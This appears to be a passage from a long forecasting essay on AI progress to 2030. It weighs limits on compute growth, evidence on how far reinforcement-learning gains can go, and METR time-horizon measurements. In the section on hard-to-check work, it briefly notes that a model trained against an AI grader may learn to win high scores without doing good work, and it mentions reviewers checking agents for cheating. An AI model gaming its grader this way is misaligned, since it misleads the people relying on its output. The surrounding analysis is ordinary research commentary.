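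Skilled labour seems a less urgent limit. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep cumulative capacity from exceeding 10^36 FLOP by 2034. Twenty million H100s could perform about 6 × 10^29 operations in a year, so the industry would need to grow roughly fivefold every year to reach that ceiling.

### Electricity

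Forecasts of electricity use are much lower than the chip forecasts imply. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to nearly double by 2030 and thinks bottlenecks rule out the more aggressive scenarios, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). In the table above, AI's power use rises about ninefold in four years. Even if AI used only a quarter of data-centre electricity at the start, that increase alone would triple the total. DNV's *Chart of the month* (2026) also projects that growth in AI's power use will shift from exponential to steep but linear, with data-centre demand rising fourfold by 2040.

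The two sets of forecasts can't both be right. The chip forecasts probably deserve more weight for 2026 and 2027, because labs have already signed contracts for much of that capacity. They deserve less after that, when the industry would have to find sites and grid connections for 70 GW or more a year.

Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if chip sales stay at their current level. Another tenfold increase would bring that to 40% or more. He thinks this is possible but would require a huge number of new power plants, which regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay. Price is less of an obstacle because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. Power shortages therefore seem more likely to delay projects than to set a firm limit on growth.

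### Training runs could outgrow the chip supply

Most of these forecasts cover all AI compute, but the argument for a slowdown in capabilities depends more on the leading labs' compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the industry, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Dylan Patel expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Their compute growth could therefore stay above the industry's until about 2029, and then fall further than the industry's as the two rates meet.

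A single training run has even more room to grow. Dylan Patel said that Anthropic pretrained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, although the company had gigawatts in total. He said the RL stage used even less, at least at any one site. Most of the company's capacity went to experiments and serving customers. A lab could do a training run ten times larger without buying more chips, if it were willing to give up experiments or revenue and could coordinate that many chips on one job.

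Forecasts differ on the future balance between training and inference (running finished models). S&P Global (2026) projects that infrastructure revenue from training will grow 21% a year to 2030, while revenue from inference grows 39%. Dylan Patel expects the leading labs to move compute from inference to research and training, because they value better models more than immediate profit. Both could be right, because S&P Global's projection covers the whole market rather than just the leading labs.

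### What companies are spending now

TrendForce forecasts that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion on capital projects in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). EconoTimes also reported Bank of America's forecast that data-centre spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion by 2028. The market research firm Dell'Oro sharply raised its forecast in August and now expects more than $3 trillion by 2030, according to ServerNews' *Капитальные затраты на дата-центры превысят $3 трлн к 2030 году* (2026). JPMorgan raised its forecast by $400 billion to about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026), though this appears to be a cumulative total rather than one year's spending.

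These forecasts count different things, but even the raised ones imply a slowdown. For compute to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, which is more than twice Dell'Oro's figure.

Some of the extra spending also covers higher prices rather than more compute. Dell'Oro and TrendForce both attribute part of the increase to more expensive components, and *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that rising memory prices will push up the cost of AI servers. While banks and research firms raised their dollar forecasts for 2030, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of 2030 compute from 435 GW to 300 GW.

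Wall Street expects spending to level off much sooner. The consensus forecast shown by Vanguard is for hyperscalers to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. On that forecast, Nesov's 1.4-fold scenario would begin around 2028. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). *Global AI infrastructure spending could top $31T, PwC estimates* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a much longer projection of more than $31 trillion through 2050. That averages about $1.2 trillion a year, also close to today's level.

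Hyperscalers' capital spending is catching up with the cash they generate from operations. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five largest was growing about 70% a year and cash from operations about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026 for the group, in early 2027 for Alphabet and later that year for Meta. Amazon was already close. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion in the year to March 2025 to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, according to The Next Web, even though its cash from operations rose 30%.

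Companies have so far found other sources of money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part, which the chip company Broadcom partly guarantees, and 8.5% on a smaller, unguaranteed part with a later claim on repayments. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, but much less certain for later spending. Dylan Patel's firm expected $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, about $5 trillion of it borrowed.

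### Whether AI revenue could postpone the slowdown

The leading AI companies' annual revenue is about $100 billion, according to Todd. It grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold annual rate in the first nine months of 2026. Capital spending is about ten times as large but is growing only about 45% a year, according to Bank of America's figures. If revenue keeps tripling every year, it will catch up with capital spending in late 2029, or by mid-2028 if it keeps growing at the 2026 rate. This comparison is only a rough guide to how much investment AI can fund, because revenue is not profit and the same data centres also run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services.

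If revenue grows that fast, Nesov's $770 billion system no longer looks absurd, and money would mostly stop being a limit. The physical limits would take longer to overcome. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel argued optimistically that about $6 billion invested in chip factories can supply a gigawatt of new chips every year, that a gigawatt can earn perhaps $100 billion a year, and that someone will surely pay to remove a bottleneck worth that much. Dylan Patel agreed that suppliers will expand but thought the signal takes years to reach firms such as Carl Zeiss. He did not expect labs to pay for that expansion before 2029.

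Epoch AI's lead times suggest the same. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so money invested in 2028 adds chips in 2032 or 2033. High revenue probably can't prevent growth from slowing around 2030, but it could help growth pick up again by the mid-2030s. A forecaster who expects this should put a higher probability on AI arriving in the mid-2030s than one who expects a permanent slowdown.

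Until new factories open, much of the extra revenue would go toward higher prices for computing capacity. A megawatt of AI capacity usually rents for $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. SpaceX has already sold some capacity for $25 million or more. Labs that outbid others get a larger share of the chips without increasing the total supply.

Revenue growth may also be weakening already, given SemiAnalysis's reasons for its November cut. Dylan Patel had warned that revenue growth would slow if governments or safety concerns kept labs from releasing their best models.

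### A gradual easing or a crash

Most of the supply-side forecasts show growth slowing gradually. Todd notes that the AI Futures Project's projection does too, and that it roughly matches OpenAI's own. Nesov, by contrast, thinks that if AI has not paid off by about 2029, many AI companies will become irrelevant or go bankrupt in the early 2030s, and investment will then recover from a lower level.

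Flat spending and a crash in spending lead to the most different growth rates in the first few years. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles in 2029, so that half of the stock at the end of the year is new, and suppose each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year. If spending then stays flat, the stock grows 1.7-fold in 2030, 1.6-fold in 2031 and 1.5-fold in 2032, and annual growth slowly approaches 1.4-fold. If spending instead halves in 2030 and stays there, growth drops to about 1.35-fold that year. A crash therefore causes an immediate slowdown that would take most of a decade under flat spending. Compute still grows after a crash because the existing chips keep running, and surviving labs could rent them cheaply.

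Heavy borrowing makes a crash more likely than it was when companies paid out of their own cash. Growth could also stop suddenly if China invaded Taiwan, which would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%.

### The range of dates and growth rates

| Projection | What limits growth | When growth slows | Later growth in computing power, per year |
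| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nesov, original | Money for one training system | After 2028 | 1.4× |
| Nesov, after the replies | The same, with spending up 1.1× a year | After 2028 | 1.55× |
| Todd | Lithography machines | From 2029 | 1.5× |
| Europe 2031 | Chip supply | Gradually, to 2031 | About 1.7× in 2031 |
| Dylan Patel | Chips, power and finance | Gradually, from 2026 | About 2× in 2029 |
| Epoch AI, lead times | Construction time | Gradually, to 2035 | About 2.1× on average from 2025 |

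The last row converts Epoch AI's 1.5-fold growth in dollars at Nesov's rate of price improvement.

The world's AI compute has been growing about threefold a year. That growth has probably started to slow, and it seems likely to fall to twofold a year around 2029 and 1.4- to 1.7-fold in the early 2030s. A financing crisis could slow growth that much as early as 2027 or 2028. If revenue keeps multiplying and the leading labs keep taking a larger share of the chips, the slowdown might not affect those labs until about 2032.

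In orders of magnitude, this is a decline from 0.5 a year to about 0.3 in 2029 and then to between 0.15 and 0.23. The worked example's 0.2 is a fair central figure, but its single drop in 2030 is too abrupt. Progress would also slow later than compute growth. Another commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

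## Evidence on how long reinforcement learning gains can last

The worked example compared an RL runway that lasts through 2029 with one that is over by January 2027. The earlier date looks about right if the runway ends when RL starts to add substantially to the compute used in training. If the runway ends only when extra RL stops improving models, or when labs run short of tasks to train on, nobody has shown that it has ended yet.

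### RL has filled the training budget

In May 2025, Josh You estimated for Epoch AI when RL would catch up with the rest of training in compute. His figure of a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 came from a chart in OpenAI's launch video for o3, which plots scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, against training compute. He took the axis to mean RL compute alone. This reading fits the score of an early version of o1, which got about 25% with 10,000 times less compute than o3. A model with that little total training compute would probably have got almost nothing right.

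That gave him a ratio but no absolute figure, so he used DeepSeek's R1 as a reference point. Its RL stage used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, cost about $1 million and generated some 2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This meant RL compute was a little over two orders of magnitude below that of the largest training runs. At tenfold growth every three to five months, he expected it to catch up by 2026.

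His starting point could easily be wrong. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues put the RL for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining, whereas You's figure for R1 was about a fifth. But because growth is so fast, starting five times lower would have delayed the crossing by only two to four months.

The estimate has held up well. RL made up roughly half of Grok 4's training compute by July 2025, though Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that share but not quite there. Todd's October 2026 update for 80,000 Hours puts RL at more than half of training compute, so the leading labs probably passed the halfway point between October 2025 and October 2026.

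The most specific newer figures come from Cursor, a smaller company that makes a coding tool. According to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the model, Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model and used more compute after pretraining than had gone into pretraining itself. For Composer 2.5, released three months later, Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by DataCamp, an online course company, that Cursor's own post-training made up about 85% of total compute. Cursor builds on an open model that another company paid to pretrain, so its split may not be typical of the leading labs. Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) quotes Meta as saying, without giving a figure, that it "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks".

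A lab at this point can still give RL some more compute. If RL takes half the training budget, raising its share to 90% gives a one-off 1.8-fold increase in RL compute, equal to about five months of growth at fourfold a year. The lab could also take compute from experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax.

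Newer chips may also help RL more than their added FLOP alone would. Much of RL consists of generating attempts, which is the same kind of work chips do when serving users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If labs can use those improvements in training, the number of attempts could grow faster than FLOP for a while.

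None of this brings back tenfold growth every four months, which is a thousandfold a year. But the leading labs' total compute is still growing fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

### How much each increase buys

Ord's *How well does RL scale?* contains the best-known estimate of how much a model improves with more RL compute. It compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. In one, OpenAI increased RL training, and in the other it increased inference, letting the finished model spend longer on each problem. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

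The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. The chart for o3 fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. The finished models also fit, since OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the RL compute of o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3.

Under Ord's rule, multiplying RL compute by some factor raises scores as much as multiplying thinking time by the square root of that factor. By his estimate, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 15 percentage points on a test like AIME. The table applies this to three growth rates.

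| Yearly growth in RL compute | Equivalent growth in thinking time | Gain on a test like AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000×, the pace from o1 to o3 | 32× | 45 points |
| 4×, in line with total training compute | 2× | 9 points |
| 1.5×, after a compute slowdown | 1.2× | 3 points |

On these numbers, most of the fall in RL's contribution comes when RL fills the training budget, which has already happened. A later slowdown in compute growth removes about 70% of what is left.

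Ord also estimated that a gain similar to one step between GPT-1 and GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute if it came through RL alone. Each of those steps took about 100 times more pretraining compute, so a roughly millionfold increase in pretraining produced all three, as he noted for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. By October 2025, he thought, labs had already increased RL compute about a millionfold, which had at most doubled their total training cost because they started from so little. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

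Epoch AI thinks Ord's data are too limited for firm conclusions, and its February 2026 reply also pointed out that the slope depends on the training method. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, their own method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Doubling Ord's slope would make RL as good a use of compute as inference and raise the middle row of the table from 9 points to 18. However, the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows that slopes can vary but doesn't establish OpenAI's current slope.

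The reply's other main point is that capabilities quickly get cheaper. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach that score in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

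This answers Ord's worry that each use of a capable model will stay expensive, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the next capability will arrive on time. A lab can cut the cost of using last year's abilities tenfold even if more RL adds little to what its newest models can do.

Epoch AI also thinks RL lets models do some tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of extra inference. If so, the gains on those tasks can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference, and Ord's square-root relationship understates the gains from RL. Epoch AI and Ord agree that RL works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer answers.

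Longer answers may also explain part of the shallow slope. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote steadily longer answers as its training went on, and if the compute per step rises steadily, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart. Labs can counter this by penalizing thinking time during RL training, as Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further.

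Returns do not appear to have run out since Ord wrote. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030; by his account, AI had saturated it by September 2026. A prediction of slow progress in mathematics during 2026 based on Ord's slope would therefore have been badly wrong. But labs also improved pretraining and inference during that year, so we can't tell from this result how much RL contributed.

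### Whether RL adds anything the base model lacked

The charts for o1 and o3 come from a company that keeps most of the details secret. Academic experiments are much smaller but open to inspection, and the most influential one suggests that RL has a built-in limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether RL lets a model solve problems that the base model (the same model before RL) could not.

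They gave both models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

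Yue and colleagues compared open base models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with their RL-trained versions on six mathematics tests and on coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, in some cases by nearly 30%, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

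A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read some of the answers themselves. Among the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the base model answered 25 correctly and gave at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The RL-trained model also answered 25 correctly and gave at least one sound chain for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result, and they are nearly impossible in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

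If Yue and colleagues are right, RL makes a model's good reasoning more frequent but creates no new kinds of reasoning, and the limit is roughly what the base model can do in many attempts. With all six RL algorithms they tested, the trained model's score on one attempt was still far below the base model's score on 256 attempts, which left a lot of room for improvement even under that limit.

#### What the 2026 experiments found

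Later studies mostly reproduce the measurements but differ in how they interpret them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had found, a higher score with one attempt and a lower score with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

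They also used a language model to sort the Qwen answers by strategy. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's answers to the same question. The base model may already have had these strategies but used them too rarely to appear in the 16 answers sampled per question. Their mathematical model shows that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a language model solves in a fixed number of attempts just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has.

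*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. RL training samples a few attempts, which may all be wrong, and can commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds the right one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors, which also fits the view that RL mainly selects among existing abilities.

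Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They think pass@k falls because of how researchers usually run the training. Suppose a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right. If its true success rate is one in eight, it is already almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches so that it no longer solves some other problems.

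Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average score on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. Even as this second score fell, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it lost more than it gained. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the model's score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

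*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger teacher, which reduces the apparent conflict between the two papers. A lab with the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, but it could use experts or much longer attempts by its own model.

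This dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because making existing skills more reliable can bring new tasks within reach. Todd gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes a series of steps. An AI with a 90% chance of getting each step right has only about a 10% chance of completing 20 steps, but at 99% per step it has about an 80% chance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the same argument about mathematical reasoning, where the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets better at steps it can already do therefore finds complete solutions that were out of reach before. RL might produce a model that can do a week's work instead of an hour's, even if it teaches no new steps.

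None of these experiments used a frontier model. Cheng and colleagues trained for at most 350 steps on models that a university can afford. Meta reports that RL on Muse Spark raised both pass@1 and pass@16 linearly with the logarithm of training steps, and that accuracy rose on tasks outside the training set. Sixteen attempts are too few to test the claim properly, though, because base models usually overtook their RL-trained versions only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

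### Ceilings that move

Khatri and colleagues studied how a model's score rises as RL compute increases. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 problems for testing, and recorded how often the model solved those correctly. They fitted the results with the S-shaped curve given earlier, which rises towards a ceiling.

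In the longest training run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the next 50,000, and the actual scores stayed close to the forecast. In a comparison with other popular methods, their best method, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, meaning that with unlimited compute the model would solve about 61% of the test problems per attempt. Three repeat runs suggested a margin of about 0.02 either way.

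In one of these experiments, the curve was so steep that a run that had achieved half its possible gain would achieve about 90% of it with three times the compute and 99% with ten times. A lab that multiplies its RL compute by ten every four months would get nearly all the gain available from such a curve in well under a year. The leading labs kept improving through a far larger increase in compute, so they must have kept raising the maximum possible gain or starting new curves.

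In one setting, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with little extra computation. Larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, although the longer answers slowed progress at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. The fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one model trained repeatedly on one set of problems by one method.

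In 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested the curve by fitting both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two runs. Both fitted almost equally well. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

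A straight line on a lab's chart is thus poor evidence that no ceiling is near, since the early part of an S-curve looks the same. The public experiments also used far less compute than a frontier lab could. If chips run at 30% of their top speed, 100,000 GPU-hours on the chips that Khatri and colleagues used comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, half the compute of R1's RL stage. A lab that devotes half of a 10^26 FLOP budget to RL uses nearly 200 times as much compute as those 100,000 GPU-hours provide.

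### The supply of tasks

RL uses up its training problems. It learns by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem, so a model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts are all right or all wrong. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the share of problems that the model got right at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Khatri and colleagues found that dropping problems once the model solved them 90% of the time raised the performance ceiling. As a model improves, it uses up problems faster and needs harder new ones.

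So far, developers have sustained the gains from reinforcement learning (RL). SemiAnalysis writes in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and more RL compute alone drove the gains for 18 months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models improved almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Todd counts better training environments, simulated workplaces where AI agents practise, as a major source of recent progress.

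An industry now supplies training material for reinforcement learning (RL). Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which provides data to Google DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on RL. Meta says it increased the variety of environments for Muse Spark 1.2. For mathematics and code, models can generate part of the material. For example, a lab can have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the solutions verified as correct, and train the next model on them. That model can then attempt harder problems.

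#### Longer tasks cost more

The tasks that matter most for AGI are long, and RL on long tasks is expensive because a model may work for hours before receiving a single pass-or-fail grade. The 2 trillion tokens in R1's RL stage would cover 200 million attempts at 10,000 tokens each, but only 2 million at a million tokens each. With 16 attempts per problem, those 2 million attempts would cover 125,000 problems. At R1's cost per token, each million-token attempt would cost about 50 cents. A larger model would cost several times more, which labs can still afford.

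Compute may not be the main expense, however. Someone has to build a realistic simulation of a company's software, files and customers, and write a check that the model can't pass by cheating. And if a plan takes six months to succeed or fail, a lab can't learn the result sooner by buying more chips. Todd gives a similar reason why progress could be slower than he expects, which is that AI may need years of real data from wide use before it can learn many important jobs.

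#### Work that is hard to check

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* asked whether anyone would solve RL for work that a program can't check. The evidence since then is encouraging but thin. Models can improve at tasks they weren't trained on. According to Todd, o1 got better at legal reasoning although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it for that, and SemiAnalysis notes that o3 could work out where a photograph was taken without explicit training. Labs can also have an AI grade the work, since judging a business plan is easier than writing one. But a model trained this way may learn to get high scores from the grader without doing good work.

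Cheng and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests of whether RL gains spill over to other tasks. They trained the Qwen and Gemma models on identical mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all of its other skills. These models were small and narrowly trained, while labs train on a far wider mixture of problems. Still, a lab can't assume that more RL on mathematics and code will make a model better at management or strategy.

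Experts can supply some of the training data for work that computers can't easily check. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data on health. This is slower and more expensive than training on mathematics, where a computer can check millions of answers overnight. Progress on hard-to-check work seems to depend on how quickly people can turn professional judgement into material a model can practise on. Nobody has published a good measure of how quickly this is happening.

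### Endings that could coincide with a compute slowdown

Of the three endings, only the one in the training budget has clearly happened. Returns have flattened in small experiments that reuse the same problems, but there is no public sign of a general ceiling at the leading labs. Labs also haven't run out of tasks that a computer can check. Todd expects superhuman mathematics, coding and hacking by about 2028. After that, models would have less left to learn from RL on such tasks, and further progress towards AGI would depend much more on work that is hard to check.

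If growth in compute slows between 2028 and 2030, returns to RL could easily flatten at about the same time, because most of the known ways to raise the ceiling on RL performance, such as bigger models, longer answers and larger batches, need more compute. More pretraining also needs compute, and it seems to help RL in practice as well as in small experiments. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says Cursor found that a base model that is better at predicting text performs better after RL. If compute grows fourfold a year, a lab can make its training runs ten times larger every 20 months, but at 1.5-fold growth the same increase takes almost six years.

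A shortage of suitable tasks could cause the compute slowdown. In the scenario that Todd considers the strongest case against fast progress, AI masters well-defined tasks but stays poor at long, messy ones. Once companies have automated the tasks that RL can teach, AI revenue stops growing, competitors catch up, and investors stop paying for larger data centres. RL gains and compute growth would then slow together, which would lower the yearly chance of AGI more than either slowdown alone.

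Better algorithms and training tasks could keep RL gains going despite these limits, but they are what outsiders know least about. If they drove most of the progress in reasoning models, progress slowed little when RL filled the training budget, and rapid gains could last to 2030 or beyond. If most of the progress came from multiplying RL compute, the rapid gains were over by the end of 2026, and the lower of the worked example's two totals, a 24% chance of arrival before 2030, is the better guide.

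## What capability trends have shown as reinforcement learning grew

If fast progress depended on RL compute growing faster than total training compute, it should have slowed once RL took up most of the training budget, which probably happened at the leading labs between late 2025 and October 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable part of compute spending. When the post was written, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

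By November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared in the main public measurements. This is evidence against the idea that scaling up RL compute drove most of the progress, but the measurements are weakest for the months that matter most, and other changes could have hidden a slowdown.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They set the success rate at 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's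 chance of success to the human time t:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is 50%, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

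### The pace through 2026

Before 2024, horizons doubled about every seven months. As of October 2026, METR estimated that they had doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new and harder tasks in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

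| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2024 | About 7 months | 3.3× |
| Since 2023, as of October 2026 | 4.2 months (3.4 to 5.2) | 7× (5× to 11×) |
| METR's November 2026 report | About 3.6 months | 10× |

The November figure falls inside the October estimate's interval, so the two figures don't show that progress sped up further in 2026. But they make a return to the old pace of one doubling every seven months look unlikely. The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's November report put the best public models at up to 27 hours. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

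A slowdown that began during 2026 would be harder to see. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which left too few hard ones to measure its horizon precisely. Growth from 12 hours to the 27 hours reached by November would mean a doubling time of almost eight months, about the pre-2024 pace, while growth from 5.3 hours would mean less than four months. The comparison also mixes two sets of tasks, so METR's own trend deserves more weight, but that trend is fitted to several years of models and would barely show a slowdown in the last few months.

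Cotra's forecasts show how easy it is to misread this noise. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after seeing the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although the tasks had changed by then.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check couldn't account for the possibility that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter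 than they are and might mean the true doubling time differs from the estimate.

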